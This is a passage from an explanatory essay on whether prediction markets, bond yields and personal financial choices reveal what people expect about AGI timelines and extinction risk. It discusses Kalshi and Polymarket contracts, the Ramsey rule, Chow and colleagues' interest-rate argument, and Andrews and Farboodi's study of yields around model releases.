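A buyer of "no" has no reason to care how likely extinction is, because the contract pays in full if humanity survives, and if humanity dies out, the buyer would have lost any other investment as well. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and someone who puts it at 0.1% should therefore compare "no" with other investments in the same way. Even careful, well-funded traders would push the price toward the floor and no further, whatever they believed about the danger. The 30% price was not a usable estimate of the chance of extinction, and may have reflected impatience, hopes of resale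 or a wish to publicize the risk.

### Betting on an announcement

Contracts on AGI avoid this problem, since a winner can expect to be alive to collect. The exchanges need a resolution criterion that they can check, and they have settled on a statement by OpenAI. Kalshi, an American real-money exchange, pays on "yes" if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has attained AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives undated prices for this contract and two with earlier deadlines:

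- before 2027: 15%
- before 2028: 26%
- before 2030: 44%

Polymarket, another real-money exchange, has a similar contract that ends on 31 December 2026. A statement from any official representative of OpenAI can settle it, as can a consensus of credible reporting.

The price of a bet on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by a deadline is an unreliable guide to AI timelines. One trader might give AGI a 60% chance of arriving by then. If it does, she thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI will have built it and announced it in time. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 10% chance of a premature announcement. For her, "yes" is worth 30 + 4 = 34 cents. Another trader might give AGI only a 20% chance, with the same 50% chance of an announcement if it arrives, but a 30% chance that OpenAI would announce it for publicity if it didn't. For him, "yes" is worth 10 + 24 = 34 cents. They disagree by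 a factor of three about AGI but have no reason to trade with each other. OpenAI's employees may also learn of an announcement in advance, which gives outsiders a reason not to trade.

These prices are based on little trading. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* shows that 504 traders had exchanged $78,000 on the Polymarket contract, with about $9,000 available to trade against. Traders had exchanged $3.15 million, about 40 times as much, on a contract on whether NVIDIA would be the world's largest company on 30 June. The PlayMoney adviser found only a few thousand dollars in trading on a Kalshi contract settling in 2030.

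Delayed payouts also make these prices harder to read as probabilities. If a contract costs 44 cents, has three years to run and earns no interest, while money earns 4% a year elsewhere, buying "yes" is worthwhile only for someone who gives the event more than a 49% chance, and buying "no" only for someone who gives it less than 37%. Anyone with an estimate between those figures would expect to earn more by investing elsewhere.

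Metaculus has no price floor, because its forecasters state probabilities and put up no money. Its main AGI question is also about what AI can do, and requires a single system to pass an adversarial Turing test, show general robotic ability and do well on tests of knowledge. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave October 2032 as the forecast date. Kalshi's prices seem to point to an earlier date, which is compatible with that forecast because OpenAI could announce AGI without the robotic ability that Metaculus requires. Careless Metaculus forecasters lose no money, but in the geopolitical experiments, stated probabilities matched or beat market prices when they were combined well.

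### Why short timelines should raise interest rates

The market for government bonds is far larger than any prediction market. In *AGI and the EMH* (January 2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that its real interest rates, which are what lenders earn above inflation, contain a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, that prices already reflect all public information.

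People who expect to be far richer in 2040 have little reason to save for 2040, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead by 2040 have even less reason. Both groups save less or borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract the savings that remain. Optimists and pessimists about AI therefore push the rate in the same direction. Economists summarize this in the Ramsey rule:

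r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. People's impatience is ρ, which includes the chance that they will die before using their savings, and σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to ρ, and so to r.

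In fact, the US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and it had been below zero that March. To work out what short timelines should have done to it, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. It predicts these increases:

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
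|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The chance of extinction hardly affects these results. With the 45% forecast, increasing that chance from 0% to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

If the model is roughly right, interest rates at the end of 2022 were good evidence against a market consensus that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. The model is not much use for the first two rows of the table. Without any AI, it predicts a real rate of 2.8%, which was already 1.2 points too high, and the actual 30-year rate rose by two points during 2022. Chow and colleagues attribute that rise mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. An effect of half a point would be too small to detect next to errors and swings of this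 size, so investors could have given transformative AI a 10% or 20% chance by 2043 without a visible effect on rates.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) uses forecasts from 89 countries to test whether real interest rates rise with expected growth. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. However, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, and nobody has data on growth of 30%. The paper's evidence that life expectancy affects saving comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved and invested more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both groups were responding to changes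 in how long they themselves expected to live, which doesn't prove that investors would respond the same way to a disputed risk to everyone.

According to the paper, faster growth wouldn't raise interest rates if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's, or if new products kept an extra dollar as useful as before. The risk of extinction would raise rates even in those cases.

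*Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow and colleagues, treats share prices as a poor substitute for interest rates because they are harder to interpret. A share in an AI company would be worthless after extinction, so its price combines hopes of a boom with fears of a catastrophe. The profits might go to a private company instead, or a government might seize them. Faster growth also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount future profits, so it could lower share prices.

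At the end of March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

### Whether anyone can profit from the mistake

People who think the bond market underestimates future interest rates can short long-term government bonds, because bond prices fall when rates rise. Chow and colleagues estimate that a bond fund with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points, and that at least $1 trillion is at stake in US government bonds alone. Paul Christiano, who lost the olympiad bet to Yudkowsky, had written publicly that he was short 30-year government bonds. This is some evidence that he meant what he said about AI, but the same trade pays if inflation rises or if investors lose confidence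 in the government's finances.

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that informed investors have no reason to make the trade. Its example is a machine that will pay $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. The last owner will be either dead or too rich to care about the money, so nobody should buy the machine on the last day. Anyone who bought it the day before would then have no one to resell it to, so nobody should buy it then either, and so on back to the present. Bonds differ from the machine because rates could rise before the AI arrives, but according to the reply, this would happen only if tens of millions of ordinary people had already begun to save less. It concludes that interest rates reflect the views of upper-middle-class consumers in the United States and Europe more than those of the best-informed investors.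 A reader of the appendix on share prices made the related point that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

The reply is right that shorting bonds is a bet on when other people will change their minds. An investor who expects transformative AI in 2035 should make the trade if she also expects savers to notice in 2031, since she would have four years to enjoy the winnings, but not if she expects no warning. Chow and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and answered that anyone who refuses the trade for this reason must expect AI to take over very suddenly and must also doubt that markets are good at noticing things. They added that it makes sense to borrow in order to spend or donate now, with or without a warning. But a few well-informed people can't borrow enough to move the world's interest rates, so low rates are better evidence of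 what typical savers expect than of what the best-informed investors expect.

A reader named Carl objected to the reply, saying he knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it through AI shares, because the returns were better than from betting on interest rates. They also liked cheap 30-year mortgages. Unlike the investors in the machine example, they thought property might still matter after AGI. But he agreed that most of the money in the bond market belonged to people who didn't expect explosive growth.

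### Bond yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, look at changes in interest rates instead of their level. In the July 2026 version, they examine 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If a release brings news about the future of AI that matters for the whole economy, yields on long-term government bonds should move.

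Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that news of faster progress should raise yields.

To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeatedly replaced the real release dates with random ones from the same years. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, the p-value was 0.039 for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and a weaker 0.132 for 30 days. They also sorted the releases by whether the forecast date on Metaculus's main AGI question moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases). The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.040, while the second group showed no significant change.

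The pattern held when they dropped any single release or controlled for other economic news. But the sample is small, and 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. A second test, which makes no assumptions about how laboratories time their releases, gave weaker results. With the 30-day window, it found no significant effect even for the 17 releases that brought the forecast date forward.

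The fall in yields is much better established than its meaning. In the standard model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth, or think that extinction or unlimited abundance is less likely. If slower growth were the explanation, the average release would have cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, and all 30 together by 1.47 points. That is most of America's ordinary growth of about 2%, and such a large cut is hard to believe as a reaction to better AI. When an earlier version of the paper appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the title's question with "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI news moves the price of assets with no direct connection to AI.

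Other economists have tried to explain how good news about AI could lower interest rates:

- Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), has growth rising from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people who hold safe bonds may end up with less to spend.
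- Ricardo Caballero's model also has the gains going to the rich, who save a large share of them and so push rates down.
- Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, look for an explanation that doesn't require lower growth expectations. Theirs is that growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US default, which counts against this explanation.

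Small changes in assumptions can reverse the prediction. In an earlier model, Maresca found that expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates substantially before it arrived (*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, 2025). The data are also mixed. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

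Another oddity is that yields didn't rise when the Metaculus date moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the releases around which this happened weren't bad news. Another Metaculus question asks whether AI will match humans before 2040. Its forecast rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 "slower" releases, compared with 1.3 points around the 17 "faster" ones. However, that forecast has stayed above 95% since the fall of 2023, so it could hardly register later news.

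This research weakens the 2023 argument. If AI can lower interest rates while speeding up growth, low rates no longer show that investors expect ordinary growth. Fear of extinction should still raise rates, so low rates are still evidence that investors don't widely expect AI to kill everyone soon.

### Saving less, borrowing and giving up equity

If Tyler Cowen is right that how people live reveals more about what they believe than their bets do, someone who expects AGI by 2030 should live differently from someone who expects it in 2070. But the same forecast can justify opposite choices, and most of these choices also have ordinary explanations.

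Saving less for retirement is the most obvious example. Someone who expects extinction, or abundance for all, has less use for a pension, but someone who expects AI to take their job while the owners of capital get rich should save more. This second motive is especially strong in Maresca's 2025 model, where each household's share of AI labor depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. A large pension is therefore weak evidence that its owner doubts short timelines, and people may have small pensions only because they have trouble saving.

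Even a serious belief in doom should have only a modest effect on saving. Suppose someone invests $100 for 30 years at 4% above inflation, which gives them $324 at the end. If they see a 40% chance that money will be useless by then, the average useful return is $195, as if they had earned 2.2% a year instead of 4%. Many people would save somewhat less at 2.2%, but few would stop. Some might not change their plans at all, because they may plan only for the futures in which a pension is of use.

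Borrowing is equally hard to interpret. A 30-year fixed-rate mortgage suits someone with short timelines, because the payments stay the same if growth pushes interest rates up and would stop if the world ended. It also suits anyone who wants a house or worries about inflation.

A career change is often a larger commitment than a bet. A person who leaves a well-paid job to work on AI safety for half the salary may give up more income in a year than Levy staked on chess. But the new job may also be more interesting, bring more status or be closer to friends, and the person can usually go back. The move is also weak evidence of when the person expects advanced AI, because even someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance by 2060 could reasonably decide that trying to prevent it justifies changing careers.

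Giving up equity in an AI company is harder to explain by ordinary motives, such as wanting a house or a more interesting job. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to give up his equity rather than promise not to criticize the company. His willingness to do so is strong evidence that he cared about being able to speak freely, and makes it hard to argue that he was warning about AI to make money.

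His refusal to sign is much weaker evidence about his timelines. Suppose an employee holds equity worth $1 million and sees a 70% chance that a catastrophe will come before they can spend it. By their own estimate, they would be giving up only $300,000 of useful money. An employee who expects the company to build AGI safely could value the same shares at many millions, and would sacrifice far more by giving them up. An employee who thinks AGI is decades away might still refuse to sign, simply because they object to being paid for silence.
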